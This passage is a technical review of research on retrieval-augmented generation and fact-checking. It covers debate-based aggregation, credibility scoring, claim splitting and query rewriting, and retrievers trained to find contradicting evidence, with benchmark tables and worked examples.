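A search often returns correct and incorrect documents together. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate method called MADAM-RAG to handle this. Each document goes to a separate copy of the language model, which answers the question from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary with its reasons. The copies that read the documents then see the summary and may change their answers. The process ends after three rounds, or earlier if no answer changes.

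On FaithEval, a test with deliberately altered documents, the debate was more accurate than putting all the documents into one prompt, raising Llama 3.3 70B from 27% to 43% and GPT-4o-mini from 21% to 39%. GPT-4o-mini scored 31% with no documents, so ordinary retrieval made it worse. Gains were only 2 to 6 points on RAMDocs, a harder dataset by Wang and colleagues that adds ambiguous questions and irrelevant documents.

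They then varied the amount of false information, using 200 questions that each had two right answers (for example, two people called Michael Jordan have different birth years) and one document supporting each answer. They added one, two and then three documents that all supported the same wrong answer. As the number of false documents increased, accuracy fell by 46% both for the single prompt and for Astute RAG, a method that groups documents by whether they agree with each other and with the model's memory. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell, but it remained higher than that of the other two methods at every level.

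Debate alone can't do much about this. Wang and colleagues made the false documents by replacing the right name or date in real ones, so the text may not show which documents are false. A model that can't recall the answer has three documents supporting one answer and only one supporting each of the others.

Yigit-Sert (2026) ran a similar test in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, using 100 questions about facts that people often get wrong and three passages per question. GPT-4o answered 74 correctly from memory and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. The table shows how often each model lost a right answer after reading the passages.

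| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 42% |
| 1 | 42% | 48% |
| 2 | 46% | 58% |
| 3 | 57% | 56% |

Most of the losses occurred without any false passages. The clean passages came from an automatic search of Wikipedia, and Yigit-Sert suggests that some were incomplete or irrelevant. Replacing one of them with a false passage added only 4 percentage points to GPT-4o's loss.

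The bigger change was in how the models worded their errors. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite). GPT-4o's average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three clean ones. Since the scale stops at 2, its errors with clean passages must have averaged 0.4 or less, so most were hedged. In fact-checking terms, unhelpful passages made the model more likely to answer "not enough information", while false ones made it more likely to give a confident wrong verdict. However, the test was small, and a language model wrote the falsehoods.

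### Scoring each statement's credibility

If similarity ignores reliability, a system can add a separate score for it. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, do this for questions that require facts from several documents. A language model first breaks every document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". A second model rates each statement's credibility from 0 to 10. The system then ranks the statements by a weighted average:

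reliability = 0.4 × similarity + 0.6 × credibility

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A false statement with a similarity of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.1 gets a combined score of 0.42, while a true one with a similarity of 0.7 and a credibility of 0.9 gets 0.82 and moves ahead. A third model picks a statement from the top of the list, adds it to the question and searches again, building a chain of facts until it has enough to answer. It keeps several chains going in case the first choice was wrong.

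The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave exactly the right answer on three sets of questions, mostly with one fabricated document added per question.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, no false document | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary RAG | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Dropping documents that a model rated as unreliable | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
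| ReliableRAG, credibility rated by a model | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG, preset credibility | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise the results with preset scores, in which Wikipedia's documents got 10 and the fabricated ones got 1. These scores identify the false documents in advance, so the results are an upper limit. When a model rated the documents itself, ReliableRAG beat the simpler method of dropping suspect documents by 2 to 7 percentage points. Building chains also helps with this kind of question even when no document is false, so not all of the gain comes from handling false documents better.

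The prompt tells the rating model to judge statements from its internal knowledge, so the method assumes that the model learned the relevant facts in training. The model gave a statement from Wikipedia a higher score than one from a fabricated document about 67% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Fabricated documents also contain true statements, so even a perfect rater would fall below 100%. The model would have little basis for rating claims about events after its training.

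### Looking for agreement between sources

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, rely on agreement between sources instead. Their system takes 20 retrieved passages and treats every sentence as a separate statement. It pairs up sentences from different passages that share most of their words, and a small inference model decides whether the two support or contradict each other. For the eight top-ranked statements, it also runs a search for counter-evidence, using the statement plus the words "myth false controversy dispute correction retraction". Each statement then gets a score:

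score = log(1 + n) + 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × similarity

Here n is the number of statements from other passages that support it, and trust is a fixed value for the type of website: 0.9 for Wikipedia, 0.8 for government and university sites, and 0.2 for forums. The system drops statements that score poorly or contradict the others. If the remaining statements come from fewer than two websites, or almost all of them conflict, the language model ignores the search results and answers from memory. Otherwise it writes its answer from the remaining statements.

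To test this, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini insert errors into real passages, for example by moving the International Criminal Court from The Hague to Geneva. They scored long answers by how well a separate web search supported the facts in them. GPT-4o-mini's scores, averaged over four datasets, were:

| Passages | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | 85.3 | 87.6 |
| Half altered | 53.9 | 83.4 |
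| All altered | 39.9 | 78.0 |

The model scored 75.9 from memory alone. When every passage was altered, MIRAGE rejected all the search results, so its score of 78.0 also came from memory, with the model prompted to be more cautious.

The check for at least two websites mattered most in that condition, and removing it lowered the score to 57.3. The drop may partly be a side effect of the test. The altered passages could not contain web addresses, and MIRAGE groups all passages without a known address under "unknown". If the alteration also removed the record of where each passage came from, the altered passages would all have seemed to come from one site.

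MIRAGE assumes that true statements recur across sources while false ones contradict each other. This assumption held in the test because GPT-4o-mini altered each passage separately and made different errors, but copies of a rumour repeat the same error. Before similarity is counted, a false forum statement supported by ten posts on other forums scores log(11) + 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.5, while a correct figure that appears only on a government site scores 0.4. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that falsehoods repeated across sources may look trustworthy.

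Counting sources works when most of them are right and they make their mistakes independently. If five independent sources are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If four of them copied the fifth, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If each independent source is right only 40% of the time, as may happen with a popular falsehood, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is less often than a single source.

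The search for counter-evidence is MIRAGE's main protection against a rumour that many pages repeat. When half the passages were altered, removing this search lowered the score from 83.4 to 71.0. But the search can only find a correction that someone has already published, and nobody had published one when the claim about the sharks began to spread.

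## Does splitting or rewriting the claim find the missing evidence?

MIRAGE searches for counter-evidence by changing the query and leaving the search engine as it is. Changing the query can also help find evidence that doesn't resemble the claim. Similarity search works well when a passage directly states the answer to the query, so a system can replace one hard search with several easier ones. For the claim about Acme's founder, it could search for who founded Acme, then where Mira was born, then where Alder is. Each query shares a name with the passage that answers it.

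Choosing the queries is difficult because the system must either read the results of one search before it can name Mira or Alder in the next, or guess what those results will contain.

### Splitting the claim and editing the parts

*SUCEA* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking claims that people have worded to make the evidence hard to find. The method uses a series of prompts to a general-purpose language model and needs no training. One example is the claim that *Sons and Lovers* was its author's third novel and won high regard only later. The claim doesn't name the author.

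1. The model splits the claim into parts that each state one fact, and rewrites each part so that it makes sense by itself.
2. The system searches Wikipedia for each part. Here it finds a passage saying that *Sons and Lovers* is a 1913 novel by D. H. Lawrence, which settles neither point.
3. The model edits the parts, using the retrieved passages as hints. The prompt asks it to fill in missing names, numbers and places without adding much else. Here it adds Lawrence's name.
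4. The system searches again with the edited text. This time it finds a passage that describes the book as Lawrence's third published novel and, in many people's view, his earliest masterpiece.
5. The model pools the passages for all the parts, reranks them and keeps the best ten or fewer. It then compares them with the original claim and gives a verdict.

The last step needs to use the original claim because editing can turn a false claim into a true one. For example, critics of the novel *Sister Carrie* complained that it never mentioned the name of God, and a claim writer changed this into a complaint that the book took "the Lord's title in vain". The editing step is meant to restore the source's wording, which makes a better query, but a judge given only the edited version would be checking a different claim.

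Liu and colleagues tested the method on 200 claims from FoolMeTwice, a dataset from a game in which players wrote claims to fool one another. The system searched about 21 million Wikipedia passages. The table shows how often the top ten results included at least one passage the dataset lists as evidence, depending on which steps were used and which model did the splitting and editing.

| Query | Word search, Llama 3.1 70B | Word search, GPT-4o-mini | Dense search, Llama 3.1 70B | Dense search, GPT-4o-mini |
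|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim as written | 23.5% | 23.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Split only | 28.5% | 26.0% | 49.5% | 53.0% |
| Edited only | 27.5% | 32.5% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Split, then edited without seeing any passages | 26.5% | 25.0% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Full method | 34.5% | 33.5% | 51.0% | 54.0% |

Keyword search gained most, since a missing name hurts it most. Editing helped keyword search only when the model could see the first search's results. Without those results, editing did slightly worse than splitting alone. The first search therefore has to return results close enough to the right subject to include a useful name.

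With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of all listed evidence in the top ten results rose from 19.0% to 29.5% for word search and from 42.6% to 46.5% for dense search. Verdict accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.0% with word search and from 65.5% to 73.5% with dense search. Methods that only split the claim gained at most 5 points.

Finding more of the listed evidence can't explain all of the improvement with dense search. The system got 16 more claims right, but only 7 more had listed evidence in the top ten. The extra correct verdicts may have come from useful passages that the dataset doesn't list, from the final reranking, which every partial version kept, or from chance. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the models sometimes answered from memory. Even the full method found no listed evidence for nearly half the claims.

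Reported accuracy also rose on WICE, a set of 358 longer claims from Wikipedia, where Llama with dense search went from 31.2% to 38.7%. But 60% of those claims are labelled "partially supported", so always giving that answer would have been 60% accurate.

Liu and colleagues read 50 of the method's failures and found parts too small to search for, edits that added facts from the model's memory, and edits that copied in too much of the retrieved text.

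### Letting one answer shape the next question

SUCEA edits its parts separately, so it has no explicit way to carry an answer from one part to the next. *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (2023) introduced an earlier method that does, called ProgramFC. A language model writes a short program in which later steps use the answers to earlier ones. For the Acme claim, it might look like this:

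    founder = Question("Who founded Acme?")
    birthplace = Question("Where was {founder} born?")
    verdict = Verify("{birthplace} is in France.")

The program solves the missing-name problem, but a mistake in one step carries into the next. If the first step returns Tom instead of Mira, the system looks up the wrong person's birthplace. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time.

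*Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (2026) re-ran ProgramFC with a newer model on HOVER, a dataset of claims that need several linked facts from Wikipedia. ProgramFC's macro F1 was 70 for claims that need two facts, 60 for three and 56 for four, while guessing would score about 50.

ProgramFC plans all its steps before retrieving any evidence. *Fact in Fragments* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AFEV, a system that chooses each step after finishing the previous one. It extracts one simple fact from the claim, retrieves evidence for it, and gives a verdict with a one-sentence reason. The model is then given the claim and all earlier facts, verdicts and reasons, and either writes the next fact or stops if the facts already cover the whole claim.

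Zheng and colleagues' main example of the method's strength is a claim about an ambassador of "a Catalan football club" who appeared in the film *Kickboxer: Retaliation* and won both the Ballon d'Or and the FIFA World Player of the Year award. The claim identifies the club only by its training ground. Checking the training ground shows that the club is FC Barcelona, so the next fact can name it. The fact after that names the ambassador as Lionel Messi, but the Barcelona ambassador in the film is Ronaldinho. Both players have won both awards, so the error needn't change this verdict, but it would change the verdict on a claim that was true of only one of them.

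AFEV beat the methods it was compared with on all five datasets, by about 1 to 3 points, but apparently not by finding more evidence. Zheng and colleagues measured evidence recall on three of the datasets, and on each one at least one older method had higher recall than AFEV. AFEV had the highest precision on all three, so a smaller share of the evidence it retrieved was irrelevant.

They also removed parts of the system and measured its accuracy on HOVER:

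| Version of AFEV | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 78.9% |
| Reasons not passed to the next step | 78.7% |
| No retrieved evidence or worked examples | 77.2% |
| Claim not split | 77.0% |

Splitting added almost 2 points. Passing on the reasons, which is how the name FC Barcelona reached the second fact, added almost nothing on average. These differences are so small because GPT-3.5 did nearly as well from memory (third row) as with the full system. HOVER is therefore a weak test of whether splitting improves search.

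Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LoCal*, try to catch faulty plans. Their system uses several agents, each a language model with its own task. One splits the claim into questions to answer and statements to verify, and others retrieve evidence and work through them. Two more agents then check the result:

- One checks whether the sub-tasks and their answers, taken together, are logically equivalent to the original claim. In the Acme case, this should expose a plan that looked up where the company was founded instead of where its founder was born.
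- The other assumes the opposite verdict and tests whether the reasoning still holds. If the same reasoning would justify both "supported" and "refuted", it justifies neither.

LoCal uses the two agents' confidence ratings to correct its reasoning over several rounds. Ma and colleagues report that it significantly outperformed every method they compared it with on two datasets, with varying amounts of evidence. Its checks use ordinary language, whereas some other systems translate claims into logical formulas. The checks can find a gap in the reasoning, but they depend on language models that may make the same factual error, for example about who appeared in a film.

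### Guessing what the evidence looks like

A system can also guess the missing names before it searches. In *HerO at AVeriTeC*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2024) ask a language model to write a fact-checking article about the claim, then add it to the search query. The article may be wrong, but it is not passed to the judge. To improve the search, it only has to resemble the real evidence more closely than the claim does.

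HerO generates eight such passages for each claim. It adds their text to the claim for a BM25 search that returns 10,000 sentences, and then reranks those sentences with a dense encoder. The query vector is the average of the vectors for the claim c and the N generated passages d:

v = [g(c) + g(d₁) + … + g(d_N)] / (N + 1)

where g is the encoder. Suppose the Acme claim has the vector (5, 0) and the passage about Mira's birthplace has (3, 4), so their cosine similarity is 0.60. If the model writes one passage that correctly names Mira, with the vector (3, 4), the average is (4, 2) and the similarity rises to 0.89. If it names the wrong founder and the passage's vector is (3, −4), the average is (4, −2) and the similarity falls to 0.18.

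Yoon and colleagues tested this on real-world claims from AVeriTeC, measuring how closely the retrieved sentences matched the reference answers in wording. BM25 with the claim alone scored 0.187. Adding the dense encoder raised the score to 0.260, and adding the generated passages raised it to 0.280, a much smaller gain.

HerO came second in the 2024 AVeriTeC shared task, a public competition on the AVeriTeC dataset. The official score counts a correct verdict only if its evidence is close enough to the reference evidence.

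| System | Match with reference questions and answers | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|
| InFact (winner) | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| HerO | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| CTU AIC | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.20 | 0.11 |

InFact generates questions about the claim and searches for answers. For the unemployment boast discussed earlier, one such question could be what kinds of jobs people had found, which the claim doesn't mention. HerO also generates questions, but only after retrieval, to explain how each retrieved sentence relates to the claim, so they can't affect what it finds.

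The ranking doesn't show that questions make better queries than hypothetical passages. InFact used GPT-4o, while HerO used only open models, and HerO's evidence matched the reference evidence slightly better. The model that gave the verdicts also had a large effect. When Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned this Llama model and kept the retrieved evidence the same, HerO's score on the development set rose from 0.42 to 0.58.

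In 2025, the organisers allowed only open models and put more weight on efficiency. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes HerO's successor, which still expands its queries but does this with a model of 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. The scoring also changed, so scores from the two years aren't comparable. A language model now breaks the reference evidence into single facts and checks how far they match the system's evidence, which should be fairer to sound evidence that is worded differently. No system in the 2025 competition scored above 0.1 on the label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, so better queries had not solved the problem of half-truths.

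A hypothetical passage works best when the model already has some idea of the answer. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the HerO team, examined this using passages that seven models wrote for claims from FEVER, AVeriTeC and SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. On average, the passages improved both retrieval and verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini and a dense retriever, the share of FEVER's evidence in the top five results rose from 26.8% to 37.3%, and the macro F1 of the verdicts rose from 53.1 to 55.6.

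For 84% of the FEVER claims, GPT-4o-mini's passage contained at least one sentence that the reference evidence entailed, meaning the model had already written part of the answer. The retriever found 40.0% of the evidence for those claims and 23.4% for the rest. Searches without generated passages found 26.8%, but that figure is an average over all claims, and claims a model knows nothing about are probably harder to search for anyway. The difference between 23.4% and 26.8% therefore doesn't establish that the method is harmful when the model doesn't know the answer. A fair test would compare searches with and without a generated passage on the same unfamiliar claims.

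Either way, these datasets probably overstate how well a model can guess the evidence for a new or obscure claim.

### When every part is true

Checking the parts of a claim separately can miss a false connection between them. *LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower than Earth." Both parts are true, but mass doesn't directly determine how fast a planet rotates. A system that splits this sentence into two facts will find good evidence for both and accept the claim.

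*Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy, 2025) describes false cause-and-effect links as a common reason to reject a claim. Splitting a claim also loses the causal link at the search stage, because neither "Mars has a smaller mass than Earth" nor "Mars rotates slower than Earth" is a good query for an explanation of why planets rotate at different speeds.

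Xie and colleagues took 50 PolitiFact statements that contained a logical link and ran them through three systems that split text into facts. The systems lost the link in 48%, 60% and 78% of cases. They then had GPT-4o write 1,080 passages full of faulty reasoning, and the same three systems lost more than 96% of the links in these.

Their own method adds a second check that leaves each sentence whole. A model decides whether the sentence asserts a causal, conditional, temporal or concessive ("although") link. The method then searches Google for evidence about the link, and five models vote on whether it holds. The method found 80% of the links. When it had also identified the type of link correctly, it was right about whether the link held 74% of the time. Since 78% of all the links in the dataset were false, always answering "false" would probably have done about as well.

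Half-truths are similarly hard to check by splitting, because they leave out context. The claim that unemployment has reached a record low, for example, splits only into statements about what the politician said, and none of them includes the missing context. This may be one reason why HiSS, which splits claims, missed most of the half-truths in Tang and colleagues' test.

### When splitting improves the verdict

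There is still good reason to judge the parts separately. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), strong evidence for two of a claim's three parts can obscure the contradiction of the third. *CREDENCE* therefore calls the whole claim refuted if any part is refuted, unsettled if no part is refuted but at least one is unsettled, and supported only if every part is supported.

Under a strict rule like this, each extra part adds another chance to reject a true claim. If a judge accepts about 95% of true parts and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a true claim with four parts about 81% of the time, and one with ten parts about 60% of the time.

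*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested when splitting is worth this risk. The study combined three ways of splitting text with several judges and retrieved separate evidence for each part. It took the harmonic mean of the parts' scores instead of applying a strict rule, but a single low score still counts heavily. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.25, well below the 0.5 needed for "supported". The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%.

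| Text and judge | Not split | VeriScore | Wice | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

FactScore splits text most finely, averaging 3.9 parts per Wikipedia claim and 8.7 per ChatGPT answer. It reduced performance most for the judges that were already doing well. VeriScore, which keeps only statements it classifies as checkable, produced fewer parts but tended to leave out context.

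Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Splitting helps when

A(part) · (1 − E) > A(whole) · (1 − e)

where A is the judge's accuracy on a part or on the whole text, e is the error from a single search, and E is the combined error from splitting and from all the extra searches. Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. A weak judge that is right about 65% of whole claims and 85% of parts improves from 62% to 72%. A strong judge that is right about 90% of whole claims and 95% of parts drops from 86% to 81%. Hu and colleagues did not measure e or E, so the formula explains their results without predicting how a new system will do.

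They tested the trade-off more directly by joining one to nine sentences from chatbot answers and having GPT-4o split them into a fixed number of parts. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For five sentences, it rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with three parts, then fell to 0.79 with nine. Short claims, which fact-checkers often start with, benefited least from splitting.

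Rewriting the parts of a split claim can fix some of the errors that splitting introduces. When a model checked the parts for missing context, vague references, needless repetition and changes of meaning, and then rewrote them, FactScore's balanced accuracy on ChatGPT's answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly better than without splitting.

These experiments change the search and the judging at the same time. *MiniCheck* (2024) tests the judging alone by giving the judge the relevant document. Splitting the claims made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller judges, but it multiplied the cost by two to four. There seems to be little reason to split a claim when a capable judge already has the evidence.

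For claims about numbers, the effect of splitting depends on the rest of the system. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting raised macro F1 by 31.6% on such claims, with some errors where the parts were too small or too large. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), where the model reasoned through each claim several times before answering, sub-questions lowered performance. Some of them drew the reasoning toward side issues, and the repeated attempts already covered different aspects of the claim.

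*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) suggests that splitting a claim helps when each part has its own evidence. On a dataset of rumours, giving the judge separate evidence for each part raised F1 by about 6 points, while repeating the same evidence for every part made almost no difference. On another dataset, where the parts had neither labels nor evidence of their own, splitting lowered macro F1 by nearly 7 points.

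Splitting therefore seems more useful for finding evidence than for judging it. A system can use the parts as queries and still give the judge the whole claim, including any "because" that connects them. SUCEA works this way, although Liu and colleagues didn't test whether judging the parts separately would make its verdicts worse.

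## Can a retriever be trained to find evidence that decides a claim?

Splitting or rewriting a claim changes what a system searches for, but not how the retriever scores passages. Developers can also retrain the retriever or reranker to score passages on something other than resemblance. Some researchers train it to rank passages by how strongly they contradict the claim, and others by how much they help the judge reach a verdict, whichever verdict that is. "Viti Levu is the largest island of Fiji" should rank high with either kind of training, because it both contradicts the claim about Kauai and settles it. "Mira founded Acme" doesn't contradict the claim about Acme's founder, so only training for usefulness could raise its rank.

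### One big change or many small ones

In *Contradiction Retrieval via Contrastive Learning with Sparsity*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) guess that if each number in a vector stood for one aspect of meaning, a contradiction would change a few numbers a lot, because it alters one fact and keeps the rest. Ordinary encoders don't organise meaning this way, so their method, SparseCL, trains one to do so.

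It measures how concentrated a difference is with a formula called Hoyer sparsity. For two vectors h₁ and h₂ of d numbers each,

Hoyer(h₁, h₂) = (√d − |h₁ − h₂|₁ / |h₁ − h₂|₂) / (√d − 1)

where |x|₁ is the sum of the entries of x, ignoring minus signs, and |x|₂ is the ordinary length of x. The result is 1 if the vectors differ in a single number and 0 if they differ equally in all of them.

Suppose the claim that a town had 1,200 residents has a vector of only four numbers. A restatement differs from it by (1, −1, 1, 1), and a contradicting sentence that gives 1,400 differs from it by (2, 0, 0, 0). Both differences have length 2, so distance alone can't separate the two sentences. For the restatement, the absolute values of the entries add up to 4, so Hoyer sparsity is (2 − 4/2) / (2 − 1) = 0. For the contradiction, they add up to 2, so it is (2 − 2/2) / (2 − 1) = 1.

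Training uses the usual contrastive loss but scores pairs by Hoyer sparsity instead of similarity. It treats the contradiction as the matching passage and a paraphrase as a non-matching one. Before training, the typical sparsity on one test set was 0.21 for paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated pairs, which is about what random numbers would give. After training, it was 0.28 for paraphrases and 0.63 for contradictions.

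A passage can differ from the claim in a concentrated way and still be about something else, so the final score also includes ordinary cosine similarity, from a separate encoder:

score = cosine + α · Hoyer

The weight α comes from tuning on validation data. In one example from ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments and counter-arguments, cosine similarity ranked the correct counter-argument fourth, behind three paraphrases of the query. The top paraphrase had a cosine of 0.94 and a sparsity of 0.37, while the counter-argument had a cosine of 0.79 and a sparsity of 0.50. With α at 1.78, the counter-argument scored 1.68 and the paraphrase 1.61, so the counter-argument moved to first place.

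A standard vector index can't compute Hoyer sparsity, so the system retrieves 1,000 passages by cosine similarity and then reorders them. The reordering is still fast, since scoring 100 passages took about 0.003 seconds, compared with 0.88 seconds for a small reranker.

SparseCL seems well suited to cases where a popular falsehood fills the evidence packet. Xu and colleagues added one, two and then three paraphrases of each argument to ArguAna. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, cosine similarity's score fell from 0.56 to 0.36 and then 0.27, while SparseCL's stayed at about 0.68.

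They also tried a much simpler method, which puts the words "Not true:" before the query and trains an ordinary encoder to match it with contradictions by cosine similarity. The results varied widely. With one encoder, the method scored 0.94 on contradictions written by GPT-4, nearly as high as SparseCL's 0.96, but on ArguAna it did worse than the same encoder without any training. The high score shows that cosine similarity can work despite the transitivity argument, because the added words give a sentence one vector as a query and another as a passage.

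### Contradiction as a single inner product

MOLDCAST, which Banerjee and Usbeck released in December 2026, builds this difference between queries and passages into its formula. It describes each text with a set of slots, like the blanks on a form. Each slot has a commitment a, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether the text fills in the blank, and a value v, a short list of numbers that represents what it fills in. Training determines what each slot records.

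Two texts clash if they fill in the same blank differently. For a query q and a passage d with n slots,

K(q, d) = (1/n) Σ a_q a_d |v_q − v_d|²

If either text leaves a slot blank, one of the commitments is near 0 and the slot adds almost nothing to the clash score K. The final score is the cosine similarity plus α times K, so among passages on the right subject, those that disagree with the claim rank higher.

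As written, the formula would require a separate calculation for every pair of texts. But the squared distance expands, which turns each slot's term into

a_q · (a_d |v_d|²) + (a_q |v_q|²) · a_d − 2 (a_q v_q) · (a_d v_d)

Each product now has one factor that depends only on the query and one that depends only on the passage. The system can therefore store the passage factors in advance as one vector and collect the query factors in another:

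m(d) = [a_d |v_d|², a_d, a_d v_d]

k(q) = (1/n) [a_q, a_q |v_q|², −2 a_q v_q]

The clash is the inner product of these two vectors, the same operation as in the numerator of cosine similarity. Standard vector indexes are built for this operation, so MOLDCAST can score a whole collection without first making a shortlist.

Suppose there is one slot and each value is represented by one number. Every text about the town's population has a commitment of 1, and the value is 2 for "1,200" and 5 for "1,400". The claim's query vector is then (1, 4, −4).

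| Passage | Stored vector | Clash with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement (1,200) | (4, 1, 2) | 4 + 4 − 8 = 0 |
| Contradiction (1,400) | (25, 1, 5) | 25 + 4 − 20 = 9 |
| No population given | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

If the claim were stored as a passage, its vector would be (4, 1, 2), which is quite different from its query vector. MOLDCAST avoids the transitivity problem by giving a text different vectors as a query and as a passage. The claim and its restatement both have a clash of 9 with the contradiction and 0 with each other, which would be impossible if a high score meant that two texts were close together.

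MOLDCAST also stores fewer numbers per passage than SparseCL. With 16 slots of eight numbers each, it stores 928, including the vector for cosine similarity, while SparseCL stores 1,536.

### Recognising a contradiction without the claim

Banerjee and Usbeck first compared the two methods on SparseCL's own tests. Besides ArguAna, these tests use passages from MS MARCO and HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases and three contradictions of each passage. The table again shows the ranking measure.

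| Method | ArguAna | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.597 |
| SparseCL | 0.704 | 0.909 | 0.966 |
| MOLDCAST | 0.686 | 0.927 | 0.957 |

Overall, the two methods perform equally well, and both far outperform cosine similarity on the GPT-4 passages. But when Banerjee and Usbeck examined what MOLDCAST's slots had learned, they found that one slot detected GPT-4's contradictions by their style. These passages tended to contain placeholder names such as "John Doe", phrases that played down someone's achievements, and absurd facts. One contradiction in Xu and colleagues' data describes ice hockey as a game played on grass by kicking a leather ball, so a reader could suspect it was a contradiction without seeing the original sentence.

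To measure how much this helped, they replaced each query's learned vector with the average over all queries. Cosine similarity still compared the query with the passage, but the learned part of the score now depended only on the passage. MOLDCAST kept between 79% and 95% of its advantage over cosine similarity, while SparseCL kept 79% on ArguAna, 63% on HotpotQA and 28% on MS MARCO. Much of what the methods had learned was therefore how a contradiction usually looks, which may partly explain SparseCL's steady scores on ArguAna with added paraphrases.

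SparseCL's gap in average sparsity between contradictions and agreeing pairs was several times as large on GPT-4's text as on human-written text, which is another reason for caution. After SparseCL was trained on two standard natural language inference datasets written by people, the averages were 0.38 for contradictions and 0.35 for agreeing pairs on one, and 0.42 and 0.36 on the other.

### The test on Wikipedia edits

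Banerjee and Usbeck ruled out style-based shortcuts by making each of their before-and-after sentences from Wikipedia the right answer to one query and the wrong answer to another. A reworded version of either sentence in a pair should retrieve the other. A method that always ranks the same sentence higher, regardless of the query, can therefore retrieve the right sentence for at most one of the two queries.

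They retrained both methods on 17,978 pairs of this kind and tested them on 1,966 others.

| Method | Contradiction ranked above restatement | Same, with the average query | Ranking measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1.2% | – | 0.535 |
| SparseCL | 12.1% | 1.4% | 0.569 |
| MOLDCAST | 39.9% | 12.5% | 0.621 |

SparseCL's central idea failed here. Its typical sparsity was 0.209 for contradictions and 0.210 for restatements, which is again what random numbers would give. Banerjee and Usbeck suggest that this is because each query rewords the whole sentence, so its many other differences from both versions hide the one changed fact. To check whether their training had caused the failure, they repeated it on the HotpotQA data and matched the published result.

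MOLDCAST ranked the contradiction first for 39.9% of queries, more than three times as often as SparseCL, but it still ranked the restatement first for the other 60%. Choosing between the two sentences at random would do better. Since cosine similarity prefers the restatement about 99% of the time, a program could do better still by finding the two nearly identical sentences and always picking the one less similar to the query. That rule would be useless in practice, where a claim may have no contradiction or dozens of restatements, but it shows that the 39.9% mainly measures how far the clash can outweigh a cosine score that favours the wrong sentence.

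### Fingerprints of numbers

Banerjee and Usbeck tested what the values represent by filling five sentence templates, such as "The team won ___ games that season", with the numbers from 1 to 100. Sentences with the same number in different templates clashed only about 5% as much as sentences with different numbers. MOLDCAST had learned to encode which number a sentence contains, almost regardless of the rest.

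The model had not learned how large the numbers are. On average, it treated 6 and 7 as just as contradictory as 6 and 90, so "about 1,200" and "1,250" look as contradictory as "1,200" and "9,000". It even treated "six" and "6" as about half as contradictory as two different numbers.

This works well on the benchmark, where most edits change a number and every query repeats its sentence's numbers exactly, but real claims can be less exact. A claim that more than 5 million Priuses were sold agrees with a figure of 5.264 million and conflicts with one of 4.7 million, but a fingerprint would treat both figures only as different from 5 million. It would probably also treat 1,200 residents and 1,400 houses as conflicting, although both can be true.

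The model could leave slots blank, but it filled every slot for every passage, and the 16 slots were largely copies of one another. A version with two slots ranked the contradiction higher for 39.6% of queries. The formula can express more than the model learned from these examples. Training data with rounded figures, comparisons and unrelated numbers might teach the model more.

### Separate searches for support and contradiction

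A system can also look for contradictions without a special kind of vector. *Negation is Not Semantic*, a March 2026 paper by researchers at GE HealthCare, describes a system they entered in TREC, a series of search competitions. For each sentence in an answer to a medical question, the system had to find up to three research abstracts that supported the sentence and up to three that contradicted it.

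The system runs two searches, both with BM25:

- For support, it takes the top 100 abstracts, reorders them with a reranker trained on clicks in the medical database PubMed, and keeps the best three.
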